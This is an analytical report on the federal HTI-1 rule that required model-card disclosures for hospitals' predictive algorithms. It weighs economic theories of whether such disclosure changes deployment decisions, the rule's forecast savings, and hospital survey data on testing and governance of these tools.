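# Do Mandated Disclosures About Algorithms Change How Hospitals Deploy Them?

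## What the federal rule required, and which hospital decisions it could change

Hospitals in the United States increasingly use software that predicts what will happen to a patient. A sepsis alert, for instance, uses vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic health record to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other tools estimate the risk that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge or will attempt suicide. Some of these tools come from the companies that make the record software, and a hospital that switches one on may know little about whose records it was trained on or how often it is wrong.

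From January 2025 a federal rule required developers, the companies that make the record software or the predictive tools, to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. These facts are called "source attributes" in the rule, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, issued in December 2023 under the short name HTI-1. ONC informally calls the set a model card, the term machine-learning researchers use for a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026, when a later ONC rule, HTI-5, takes effect, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on HTI-5 by GAO, Congress's audit office.

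ONC assumed that people who had the facts could judge a tool for themselves. In the preamble to the final rule, ONC (2024) wrote that it wanted users to have consistent information on whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, and that it did not aim to approve any tool or guarantee its quality. A hospital with that information might reject a weak tool, test it on its own patients, or use it only in the wards it suits. It might also file the information and change nothing, in which case it would matter mostly in legal disputes over who knew what after something went wrong.

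### How a rule for software companies reached hospitals

HTI-1 worked through ONC's voluntary certification program and placed no duty on hospitals. Developers submit their health record software to ONC-authorized bodies, which certify it against ONC's criteria. ONC acknowledged in the preamble that it has no authority to enforce or pay for the adoption of certified software, and that developers have traditionally joined the program because of its links to federal payment programs.

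The rule reaches hospitals mainly through Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers mostly older Americans. Hospitals need certified software for Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, and those that fail the program's requirements receive lower Medicare payments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which pays hospitals, refers in its payment policy to ONC's definition of a "Base EHR", the minimum that an electronic health record must be able to do. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a set of slides on the proposed rule, describes this connection and ONC's plan to add a new decision support criterion to the Base EHR definition.

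The final rule gave developers until December 31, 2024 to update their products and deliver the new version to customers, and the older criterion expired the next day. A developer that didn't update would have left its customers with software that no longer met the definition. Few companies could sell record systems to American hospitals without meeting it, so the rule reached nearly every hospital even though it bound only software makers.

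The certificate covered the record software, not the predictive tools inside it. ONC (2024) explained in a guide that developers showed conformity by attesting to it and that no test procedure existed. A developer could hold the certificate without supplying any predictive tool, provided its software let customers switch on tools from elsewhere. A hospital that bought certified software therefore had no reason to assume that anyone had examined the sepsis alert.

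### Which tools the rule covered

The rule called a predictive tool a "predictive decision support intervention" and defined it as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This covered software that had learned from examples, but not software that followed rules people wrote down. A sepsis model trained on past patients counted, as did a language model that drafts clinical notes. The SOFA index, which scores organ failure by criteria that a panel of experts agreed on, did not count, and neither did a body-mass calculation. ONC also excluded models that find patterns in unlabeled data, on the ground that nobody can check the accuracy of a prediction when the data contain no outcome to compare it with.

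Many commenters wanted a narrower definition, limited to clinical decisions or to high-risk tools. ONC refused because an algorithm that schedules appointments or allocates supplies can also affect care, and because sorting tools by risk or purpose would have meant different requirements for products that straddle the categories. As a result, the same 31 fields applied to a model that predicts suicide attempts and to one that routes patients' messages. In its published clarifications, ONC left each developer to determine whether its product counted as predictive, and said that it would not assess particular products.

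### The 31 source attributes

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), which reproduces the regulation, lists the source attributes in nine groups. For some attributes, a developer could state that the information was not available.

| Group | What the developer had to describe | Fields | Fields it could mark "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Name and contact of the tool's developer; who funded the technical work; the value the tool outputs; the type of output | 4 | 0 |
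| Purpose | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in the decision (to inform, augment or replace clinical management) | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-scope uses | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | Criteria for including and excluding data; which demographic and social variables the tool uses; how representative the data are; how relevant they are to the intended setting | 4 | 0 |
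| Fairness in development | The approach to making the output fair; the approach to managing or reducing bias | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | Where a test outside the original data took place; who ran it; how representative the outside data were; how the test worked | 4 | 4 |
| Performance | Validity and fairness in data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in data from elsewhere; references to studies of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths | 5 | 3 |
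| Maintenance | How, and how often, monitoring of validity takes place; the same for fairness; validity in local data; fairness in local data | 4 | 2 |
| Updates | How, and how often, the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance when problems appear | 2 | 2 |

The demographic and social variables were race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health and health status. Following an executive order, ONC later told developers that certified software no longer had to support the data elements for sexual orientation and gender identity.

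### What the rule left open

ONC did not prescribe measures of validity or fairness or set a minimum threshold for either, and it left the layout of the card to developers and their customers. A sepsis alert that performed barely better than chance could have had a fully compliant card. A developer could also comply by reporting only the area under the curve, which is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. A hospital cannot work out from that figure how many false alarms its nurses will get.

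The rule let developers enter "not available" in 11 of the 31 fields. Those fields covered evidence from outside the developer's own data: external testing, results in the hospital's own patients, and studies of patient outcomes. ONC's guide also let developers who supply models from the published literature state that other facts, such as the demographic makeup of the training data, were unavailable and impossible to recreate. Its examples were APACHE IV, which predicts deaths in intensive care, and LACE+, which predicts readmission.

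Developers could leave a field blank only until they knew the answer. If a customer tested a tool for fairness and the developer learned the result, the developer had to add it to the card. But the rule didn't require developers to commission outside tests, so a developer that did not look for weaknesses had less to disclose than one that found them.

A developer had to fill in the card only for tools "supplied by" the developer, which included tools it built and other companies' tools that it offered as part of its certified product. It did not have to do so for tools that the hospital built, or bought elsewhere and connected itself, even if they ran on data from the record system and displayed their alerts there. For those tools, the developer's software had to contain the 31 fields, but filling them in was up to the hospital. The same hospital could therefore have completed cards for some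 of its predictive tools and blank ones for others.

Required access was also narrow. The software had to show the card to "a limited set of identified users", which in practice meant whomever the hospital chose. If the hospital chose only a few administrators, a nurse responding to a sepsis alert might have been unable to open the card. The chosen users could also edit the card, for example to add the hospital's own test results, and ONC made clear that developers were not responsible for the accuracy of those changes.

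### The duty to manage risk

Besides making disclosures, developers had to analyze each predictive tool they supplied for risks related to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, act to reduce the risks they found, and keep policies on how they acquired, managed and used data. They also had to publish a summary of these practices at a link anyone could open without registering, and the certification body had to review the summary before issuing a certificate.

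ONC was lenient about the content. Developers could pick any risk framework, apply more rigor to some tools than to others, and leave out code and tuning details that they regarded as trade secrets. Still, this duty could improve tools even if no hospital read the paperwork. A developer that examines its sepsis alert for bias and fixes what it finds has made the alert better, whereas a card can improve care only if somebody reads it or the developer expects somebody to. If predictive tools got better after January 2025, the card would not necessarily be the reason.

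### A card for a sepsis alert

The card below is invented and describes no real product. Its entries show what a conscientious developer might have written.

| Group | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Sepsis risk score from a record-software company, which paid for the work itself. The output is a prediction: a number from 0 to 100, refreshed every 15 minutes. |
| Purpose | Warns nurses and doctors on general wards that an adult may develop sepsis within six hours. Informs clinical judgment. |
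| Out-of-scope uses | Children, maternity patients, intensive care. Less reliable where laboratory results arrive late. |
| Training data and inputs | 400,000 adult admissions to three urban teaching hospitals; stays under 24 hours excluded. Uses age and sex, not race. No rural patients. |
| Fairness in development | Developer compared missed cases by race, sex and language, and retrained the model once to narrow a gap. |
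| External validation | University team tested the score on 50,000 admissions to a group of community hospitals, whose patients were older and more often white. |
| Performance | At an alert score of 60, same-source data: sensitivity 70%, specificity 85%. Community hospitals: sensitivity 50%, specificity 85%. Sensitivity differs by up to 3 points between racial groups in same-source data. Fairness in outside data: not available. Effect on patient outcomes: not available. |
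| Maintenance | Developer reviews validity and fairness once a year. Results in local data: not available. |
| Updates | New version every two years. Schedule for corrections: not available. |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the alert catches, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire. A hospital can use these two figures to forecast its own alarms. Among 1,000 ward patients, 60 of whom develop sepsis, an alert that works as it did at the teaching hospitals would catch 42 of the 60 cases and also fire for 141 of the 940 patients without sepsis, so 23% of alerted patients would have sepsis. If it works as it did at the community hospitals, it would catch only 30 of the 60 cases with the same 141 false alarms, and 18% of alerted patients would have sepsis.

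A community hospital that read this card would have reason to test the alert before trusting it. If nobody had run the outside test, the developer could have written "not available" in those fields and still complied with the rule, and the hospital would have seen only the figures from the teaching hospitals.

### The decisions a card could affect

A hospital makes several choices about a predictive tool, and the source attributes are more relevant to some than to others. The choices below are in the order a hospital usually faces them.

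1. Whether to buy the tool. ONC gave access to the card to users of the software, and the regulation did not oblige a developer to show it to a prospective customer. A buyer could read the public risk summary or ask for the card during negotiations. For a tool that arrives as part of the record system there may be no separate purchase to influence.

2. Whether to test it on the hospital's own patients first, which specialists call local validation. Training data from hospitals unlike the buyer's, or a blank where the external test should be, are reasons to do so.

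3. Whether to switch it on. The regulation treated this as a distinct act: the software had to let identified users select the tools they wanted. Intended use and performance matter most here, along with the name of whoever paid for the work.

4. Where to limit its use. The fields on intended patients and out-of-scope uses apply directly, and a hospital that took the invented card seriously would keep the alert off its maternity ward.

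5. Where to set the alert threshold, and who receives the alert. This takes performance figures at a stated cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more cases and raises more false alarms, and the hospital has to decide how many of the latter its staff will tolerate before they stop responding.

6. How to monitor it. The card gives a hospital a baseline to compare later results with. The rule helped less than it might have here, because it required certified software to collect users' feedback, and to let the hospital export it, only for alerts that follow published evidence or guidelines. Predictive tools had no such requirement.

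7. Whether to switch it off. A card can inform this choice only if someone keeps it current. Developers had a continuing duty to do so from January 2025, although the fields for local results depended mostly on the hospital's own work.

Bedside clinicians make almost none of these choices. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the end of the requirement, argues that the card's real readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who could ask for it before a tool went live and hold the developer to it later. The commentary doesn't report how many hospitals had teams that did this. Any effects of the rule are therefore more likely to appear in committee decisions, contracts and system settings than in clinicians' clicks.

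### What would count as evidence

One hypothesis is that hospitals make the seven deployment decisions above differently because of what the cards contain. The other is that disclosure only moves liability, changing who takes the blame but not what hospitals decide.

If the content of a card influences hospitals' decisions, hospitals should restrict or reject tools with poor external results more often than tools with good ones, or test tools locally when the external fields are blank. A general rise in local testing after January 2025 would be weaker evidence, because hospitals were learning about predictive tools from many sources at the time. A better comparison is between supplied tools, which came with cards, and unsupplied tools, which came with empty forms. If cards matter, hospitals should have begun to treat the two groups differently. This comparison is still flawed, because a hospital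 that builds or buys its own tool probably knows more about it to begin with.

Disclosure could lead hospitals to use predictive tools more or less. ONC expected more frequent and better documented local testing, and it also expected greater trust to lead hospitals to use the tools more widely. A hospital that turns on a sound tool because its card was reassuring has changed its decision just as much as one that turns off a bad tool.

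Developers might also change their products because they must disclose information about them, a response that researchers who study food labels call reformulation. For example, a developer might retrain its sepsis model to avoid publishing an embarrassing figure, which would benefit even hospitals that never opened a card. The risk management duty took effect at the same time, so its effect would have to be separated from that of disclosure before disclosure could be credited with the change.

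Evidence for the second hypothesis would be that hospitals made the same decisions while the paperwork around them changed. Developers would list more out-of-scope uses. Contracts would cite the card as proof that the hospital knew a tool's limits, and defendants would use it as evidence in court. A hospital that had the caution on file and still ran the hypothetical alert on its maternity ward would find it harder to blame the developer than a hospital that had received no caution.

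Some facts fit both hypotheses, so they do little to show which is right. Developers published the cards, but this shows only that they complied. Hospital executives tell surveyors they value transparency, but their answers do not show what they did with the disclosed information. Clinicians rarely opened the cards, which was one of ONC's reasons for ending the requirement, but that also fits both hypotheses because clinicians make few of the decisions at stake. Both hypotheses could also be false, and the cards may have changed neither what hospitals did nor who was responsible for it.

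## What theories of disclosure predict

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces mandatory disclosure in the United States to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Congress has since extended it to company accounts, loans, toxic chemicals and food. Economists and legal scholars have developed rival explanations of when disclosure works, and five of them are relevant to HTI-1. They differ mainly on who has to read a card before it changes anything, and one implies that nobody has to.

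### Good developers might disclose anyway

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave a reason to think that mandates are unnecessary. If sellers can make truthful, checkable claims at no cost, buyers will take silence as a bad sign, so nearly every seller will disclose. Economists call this process unraveling. Paul Milgrom reached the same result in 1981.

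Suppose five companies sell sepsis alerts that catch 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of cases, with equal numbers of false alarms, and hospitals cannot tell which is which. If no company publishes its results, hospitals will expect each alert to catch the average, 70%, so the company at 90% gains by publishing. The average among the silent companies then falls to 65%, and the companies at 80% and 70% publish too. The remaining two average 55%, so the company at 60% publishes. Hospitals now know that the last silent company has the worst alert.

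The argument fails once disclosure costs money. If an outside test costs $12,000 and each extra point hospitals expect of an alert brings its maker $1,000 in sales, the companies at 90% and 80% still publish. The company at 70% would gain only $10,000 by publishing, because hospitals already expect 60% from the three silent companies, so it stays silent. Hospitals then treat the 50% and 70% alerts as equally good. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a later survey of the theory, Milgrom (2008) discusses whether sellers test too little or too much when testing is expensive.

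Dranove and Jin count a seller's own report as quality disclosure only if somebody can independently verify it. A hospital cannot verify a developer's accuracy figure without running its own test, and the bodies that certified the software did not run one. Many predictive tools also come with the record system, so a developer that discloses nothing may not lose a sale.

Dranove and Jin conclude that unraveling often does not happen in practice. Industries have also fought mandates that, according to the theory, should trouble only their worst members. American restaurants opposed a 1998 requirement in Los Angeles County to post hygiene grades, and hospitals opposed a federal proposal in 2000 to make them report fatal errors.

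ONC did not expect unraveling either. The economic analysis in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the full text of HTI-1, describes a market in which developers know how good their models are and buyers do not. ONC worried that good but expensive developers would leave this market because buyers could not recognize them. It considered but rejected a voluntary database, expecting few developers to join because some would not want their models' performance known.

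The mandate changed what it meant for a developer to report no outside test results. Before 2025, the developer might have run no such tests, or run one and disliked the result. Under HTI-1, if a developer honestly answered "not available," no result existed.

The end of the requirement will test the theory. If unraveling works in this market, developers with good tools will keep publishing cards after December 28, 2026, and hospitals will infer that developers who stop have worse tools. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, which would get them the same facts, though they would have to bargain for them.

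### A card matters only if it could reverse a choice

Decision theorists put a price on information by asking how much better a person would choose with it:

*Value of a card = expected payoff of the best choice after reading it − expected payoff of the best choice now*

The hospital has to estimate the first term before reading the card, so it averages over everything the card might contain. If it would make the same choice in every case, even a perfectly accurate card is worth nothing to it.

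In an invented example, a sepsis alert comes bundled with a hospital's record system. The hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the alert is good, which would be worth $100,000, and a 30% chance that it is poor, which would cost $150,000. Switching it on has an expected payoff of 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $150,000 = $25,000, and leaving it off has a payoff of zero, so the hospital switches it on.

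Now suppose the hospital has a card for the tool, and that 40% of poor tools and 10% of good ones have a worrying entry on their cards. The hospital will see such an entry 19% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), and the tool will then be poor in 12 cases out of 19. Switching it on would lose about $58,000 on average, so the hospital leaves it off. The other 81% of the time, it switches the tool on. Its expected payoff is now 0.63 × $100,000 − 0.18 × $150,000 = $36,000, where 0.63 and 0.18 are the chances of a good tool and a poor tool with a clean card.

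The card is therefore worth $11,000. If reading it and checking its claims would cost more than that in staff time, ignoring it is rational. A perfect card, which flagged every poor tool and no good ones, would be worth $45,000.

The same card has a different value for hospitals with different opinions of the tool:

| Chance that the tool is good, in the hospital's view | Expected payoff without the card | Expected payoff with the card | Value of the card |
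|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 (leaves it off) | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $0 (indifferent) | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 70% | $25,000 (switches it on) | $36,000 | $11,000 |
| 80% | $50,000 (switches it on) | $54,000 | $4,000 |
| 90% | $75,000 (switches it on) | $75,000 | $0 |

A hospital that is 90% sure of the tool would switch it on even after reading a worrying entry. On this account, low readership proves little, since hospitals don't need cards on tools they have already made up their minds about. Disclosure would be more likely to have an effect when hospitals are undecided and mistakes would be serious.

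A warning also has to be much more common on poor tools than on good ones to change a hospital's decision. In the example, it would have to appear at least 1.6 times as often on poor tools. HTI-1's "not available" entries may not meet that threshold. If 90% of poor tools and 70% of good tools had no outside test, a hospital that saw that entry would still switch the tool on, because it would expect to gain about $11,000.

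A hospital that can cheaply validate an algorithm on its own patients has less need of a card. If the hospital in the example could run a perfect test on its own patients for $30,000, it would run the test whatever the card contained, and the card would be worth nothing. Cards should matter most to hospitals that cannot afford to test, but those hospitals may also have nobody on staff who can interpret an accuracy figure.

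Hospitals could also share the work. Dranove and Jin note that disclosure is attractive when its total value to buyers is large compared with the cost of collecting the information. If a purchasing group read one card for fifty hospitals, each hospital would need to gain far less than $11,000 for the review to be worthwhile.

### Information has to fit people's routines

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when users can apply the information to decisions they already make, and when the people who disclose notice the users' response and change what they do. A restaurant's hygiene grade fits this account well. Diners see it in the window as they choose where to eat, and an owner with a bad grade sees them walk past.

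On this account, a card can affect a hospital's decision if it reaches the committee meeting about whether to switch a tool on. If a hospital already holds such meetings and requires a card before each one, the account predicts that some decisions will change. If it has no committee, the account predicts that the cards will go unused in the software. HTI-1 fitted this routine badly in one respect, because it gave prospective buyers, who might have had more leverage, no right to see a card.

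Tools were also hard to compare. Dranove and Jin regard standardized measurement, which lets buyers compare sellers, as a distinguishing feature of disclosure. HTI-1 standardized the questions but let each developer choose its own measures. A committee could not rank two sepsis tools if one tool's card gave the area under the curve and the other's gave sensitivity at a particular alert score.

In its comment on the proposed repeal, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) asked ONC for a short set of disclosures closer to what a department uses: the tool's intended role, its users and workflows, the patients it suits and excludes, and its known failure modes, including the situations in which it commonly misses disease. It wanted these in a standard, easily accessible form. Most of them correspond to fields among the 31, which suggests that radiologists saw a use for some of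 the content but had doubts about the full set.

In this account, disclosure affects developers only if they learn how hospitals reacted. If a hospital reads a card and raises the alert threshold without telling the developer, the developer has no reason to improve the model. The account therefore predicts a weaker effect on developers than on well-organized hospitals, unless customers complain or cancel.

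### Mandated disclosures usually go unread

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure fails as a method and that better forms will not fix it, because people skip disclosures, misunderstand the ones they read, and seldom use what they understand. Lawmakers keep mandating disclosures because they look cheap and seem to leave everyone free to choose.

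Part of the problem is that disclosures accumulate, even though each may be reasonable alone. A hospital with 40 supplied predictive tools would have had 1,240 fields to read, and their contents could change with every update. A regulator's natural response to an omission is to add another field, which makes the problem worse.

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, made a similar diagnosis in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), its proposal to repeal the requirement. It reported that, according to developers, most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the source attributes during care.

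Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about patients, borrowers and shoppers, however. Hospitals can pay people to read disclosures, so they may read more carefully than consumers do. If hospitals skip cards because most are not worth the trouble, as the value-of-information account holds, they should still read the cards for expensive tools they have doubts about. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, hospitals will neglect those cards too.

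### Developers might improve tools before anyone reads

The last theory is about sellers rather than readers. It predicts reformulation, meaning that sellers change their products because they have to disclose information about them. A developer that must publish its sepsis alert's sensitivity has to measure it first, and may retrain the model before any hospital sees the disclosure.

Disclosure puts pressure on a developer only if it expects some customers to read the cards, but a few readers may be enough. Suppose a developer has 400 hospital customers and one in twenty reads cards and drops weak tools. A bad figure could then lose it 20 contracts, which may be worth more than retraining would cost. ONC hoped for this kind of pressure when it wrote that users would choose fairer models and so reward the developers that made them.

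Governments might also use the disclosures. Dranove and Jin credit the disclosure of cars' rollover risks, which Congress mandated in 2000, with encouraging the minimum rollover standards that followed in 2005. A regulator with a few years of sepsis cards could in principle have set a minimum standard for sepsis alerts in the same way.

Developers have other ways to respond. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who use private information to raise their ratings in ways that harm buyers. A developer that can choose its own measures could report the one that makes its tool look best. It could also drop a weak tool from its product and let hospitals connect another company's tool, for which it would not have to provide a card.

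### The savings ONC expected

ONC used its own theory of disclosure to forecast HTI-1's benefits. It expected the cards to make hospitals use predictive tools more often and choose better ones, and it estimated the savings for two problems: sepsis, and hospital admissions that good outpatient care might prevent. For sepsis, the first year of benefits came from one multiplication:

*$24 billion × 2% × 5% × 50% = $12 million*

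Sepsis admissions cost $24 billion a year. ONC assumed that hospitals would apply better tools to 2% of those admissions in the third year after the rule, and that this share would rise by two percentage points a year to 16% in year ten. It also assumed that the better tools would catch an additional 5% of sepsis cases, and that each additional case caught early would cost half as much to treat. Under these assumptions, the savings over the decade came to $432 million before discounting. The same assumptions gave $607 million for preventable admissions, which cost $33.7 billion a year.

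ONC also ran its forecast with sensitivity gains of 2.5 and 10 points, and with use growing by one and three points a year. Total savings for sepsis and preventable admissions then ranged from $260 million to $3.1 billion. The ASTP/ONC proposal later described the forecast as savings of up to $3 billion for sepsis, but that figure also includes preventable admissions. By ONC's original numbers, savings for sepsis alone are at most about $1.3 billion.

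For a card to produce those savings, several things have to happen in turn.

1. The developer has a figure that separates good tools from poor ones, and enters it.

2. Somebody at the hospital reads the figure in time to act on it. ONC cited studies in which people who used nutrition labels ate differently, and conceded that it was hard to transfer those findings to predictive tools. It offered no study in support of the 2%.

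3. The hospital has a better tool available and adopts it. ONC noted that most hospitals still relied on older scores such as SOFA, so much of the gain would have to come from hospitals using a predictive tool for the first time.

4. The new tool is more sensitive in that hospital. ONC took its starting point of 81% from the median of published evaluations, which ranged from 64% to 98%. It also reported that one widely adopted sepsis model had caught only 33% of cases in a later test. Tools in use may therefore be much worse than the published ones, which leaves more room for improvement and less reason to trust a card.

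5. Staff act on the additional alerts soon enough to help. ONC's formula has no term for the extra false alarms that a more sensitive setting can bring.

6. Early treatment halves the cost of the admission. ONC cited an evaluation in which a sepsis tool reduced deaths by 39.5% and length of stay by 32.3%, but acknowledged that the same model performed much worse in a separate evaluation.

The five accounts disagree about steps 2 and 3, and ONC relied on assumptions for both. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, the 2% should be close to zero, and the whole forecast would no longer hold. ONC's cost estimate is also incomplete. ONC estimated that developers would spend between $85 million and $678 million over ten years, but it left out the time hospital staff would spend reading the disclosures. At the top of the cost range and the bottom of the benefit range, the rule's costs exceed its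 benefits for these two problems, though ONC expected other benefits that it could not quantify. Nobody commented on the analysis during the rulemaking.

The forecast also gives little help in judging the rule after two years. About 72% of the expected sepsis savings fall in years seven to ten, and the $12 million in the first year of benefits is one two-thousandth of what sepsis admissions cost. No national statistic would register a saving of that size. Hospitals' decisions are a better place to look, and there the accounts lead to different expectations:

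| Account | When disclosure changes something | What to expect in hospitals | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unraveling | Claims are cheap to make and easy to check, and buyers distrust silence | Little change from the mandate, because good developers had already disclosed; hospitals avoid silent ones | Good developers stayed silent before 2025, or hospitals bought from silent ones without hesitation |
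| Value of information | The card could reverse a choice, and reading it costs less than the expected gain | Staff read cards for costly, doubtful tools and ignore the rest | Hospitals ignore cards even when a mistake would be expensive and they are undecided |
| Fit with routines | The card reaches a committee that is about to decide, in a form it can compare | Changes where a review committee already exists, and few elsewhere | Hospitals with committees and hospitals without them respond alike |
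| Unread disclosure | Almost never | No change in buying, testing, limits or switching off, whatever the card contains | Hospitals reject or restrict tools because of particular entries |
| Anticipation | The developer expects a reader whose reaction would hurt | Better tools everywhere, including in hospitals that never open a card | Tools with cards improve no faster than similar tools without them |

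## Surveys of how hospitals choose and test predictive tools

Most of the national figures researchers use on hospitals' predictive tools come from the American Hospital Association (AHA) information technology survey. The AHA, a trade body, sends the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, fill it in. ONC has been a partner in the survey since 2008 and funds it.

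The AHA first asked hospitals about predictive tools in 2023. The 2023 and 2024 survey waves cover what hospitals did before HTI-1's January 2025 deadline. The 2025 wave, which ran from April to October, is the first to cover what they did under the rule.

### What the AHA asked

In 2023 and 2024 the AHA asked whether a hospital used "any machine learning or other predictive models" that displayed results in its electronic record or in an app opened from the record. Older statistical scores such as APACHE IV counted, as they did under HTI-1. Hospitals that answered yes then reported who had developed their models, what they used them for, and what share they had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", with separate answers for accuracy and bias (all, most, some, few, none or don't know). In 2024 the AHA added a line on evaluation or monitoring after launch and a question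 about who was accountable for evaluating models.

The words "or health system" make the answers harder to interpret. A small hospital could truthfully answer "all" if its chain had tested every model on patients at a flagship hospital in another state. Those tests might not reveal that a sepsis alert fails on the small hospital's own wards.

The AHA did not ask whether a hospital had rejected a tool, kept it off certain wards, changed its alert threshold or switched it off, all decisions that a card might influence. Even complete and accurate answers would therefore cover only use, testing and monitoring.

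### Use and testing before the rule took effect

In the ONC brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) compared the first two waves. The testing and monitoring columns below cover only hospitals that used predictive tools. The first figure is the share that evaluated all or most of their models, and the bracketed figure is the share that evaluated at least a few.

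| Wave | Acute care hospitals that responded | Use predictive tools | Test for accuracy | Test for bias | Monitor after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2023 | 2,547 (58%) | 66% | 63% (80%) | 44% (73%) | Not asked |
| April to September 2024 | 2,253 (51%) | 71% | 71% (82%) | 57% (74%) | 58% (79%) |

The share of hospitals that did any testing barely changed between the two years, but more of them said they had tested all or most of their models, an increase of 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias.

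The first widely reported account of the 2023 wave, published by Paige Nong and four colleagues in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, made hospitals look worse. Their sample was 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), which reproduces the abstract, reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The article concluded that 56% of the hospitals had not reported testing for bias. But Chang and colleagues found that 73% had tested at least a few models for bias in the same year, and that 44% had tested all or most. Nong and colleagues probably counted only the hospitals that tested all or most, which would mean that many of the 56% had done some testing.

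*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed both waves with its own exclusions. Its testing figures nearly match ONC's, but it puts use at 73% to 76%, so a gap of a few points between papers can come from the analysts' choices.

In 2024, 15% of respondents chose "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. Chang and colleagues appear to have kept these hospitals in the denominator. If so, only about 3% said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, and nearly every respondent who knew the answer reported at least some accuracy testing.

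The 2024 wave also gives the only published national figures on governance. Among hospitals that used predictive tools, 66% had a committee or task force for them, 60% held department leaders accountable, and 41% held IT staff accountable. About three quarters named more than one responsible party, and 3% named none. Disclosure may work by fitting into existing routines, and most of these hospitals already had a committee that could have considered a card. The AHA didn't ask what the committees looked at, so finding out would require interviews with their members.

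### Which hospitals test their tools

Hospitals vary widely around the national averages. The figures below come from the same ONC brief. The testing and monitoring figures are the shares of hospitals using predictive tools that tested or monitored all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive tools, 2024 | Test for accuracy, 2023 | Test for accuracy, 2024 | Test for bias, 2023 | Test for bias, 2024 | Monitor, 2024 |
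|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 64% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Market-leading record vendor | 90% | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% | 63% |
| Any other record vendor | 50% | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% | 49% |
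| Government-owned | 44% | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

Small hospitals that use predictive tools test them almost as often as large ones, although fewer small hospitals use them at all. Testing varies much more with whether a hospital belongs to a system and which company makes its record system. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose by 11 points among customers of Epic, the market leader, and fell by a point among other hospitals. It rose by 10 points in hospital systems and fell by 3 in independent hospitals. These increases came before the deadline for supplying disclosure cards.

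In both years, the same share of for-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy as for bias, while in every other group bias testing was less common. A few large chains may have given one answer for all their hospitals. The 2024 sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals, so their answers could have determined the result.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, an account of the Nong study, reports that local testing was more common in hospitals with higher profit margins. It was also more common in hospitals that built their own models than in those that got them from their health record vendor. Nong and colleagues attributed the second difference to skills, since a team that can build a model can usually test one.

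Hospitals that used models for billing or to follow up outpatients were less likely to test them than hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks. Nong and colleagues suspected that hospitals mistakenly believe administrative tools are safer. Nong warned that billing and scheduling tools can worsen disparities in care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Billing and scheduling were also the fastest-growing uses. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals that used predictive tools, the share with a billing model rose from 36% to 61% in one year, and the share with a scheduling model rose from 51% to 67%. HTI-1 covered these tools too, so if cards prompted testing, billing departments had room to do more of it.

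### How much hospitals take from their record vendor

In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from the company that makes their record system, 52% used models from a third party, and 50% used models they had built themselves. In 2023, 26% of hospitals using such models had them from all three sources and 24% relied on the record vendor alone, according to Fierce Healthcare's report on the Nong study.

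The hospitals that test least rely most on the vendor. Among critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, 90% of those using predictive models had vendor models in 2024 and 36% had third-party ones. Among independent hospitals, 82% had vendor models and only 23% had built any. On the value-of-information account, these hospitals had the most to gain from a card. But that gain would be better choices among tools, which the AHA didn't measure, and not necessarily more testing.

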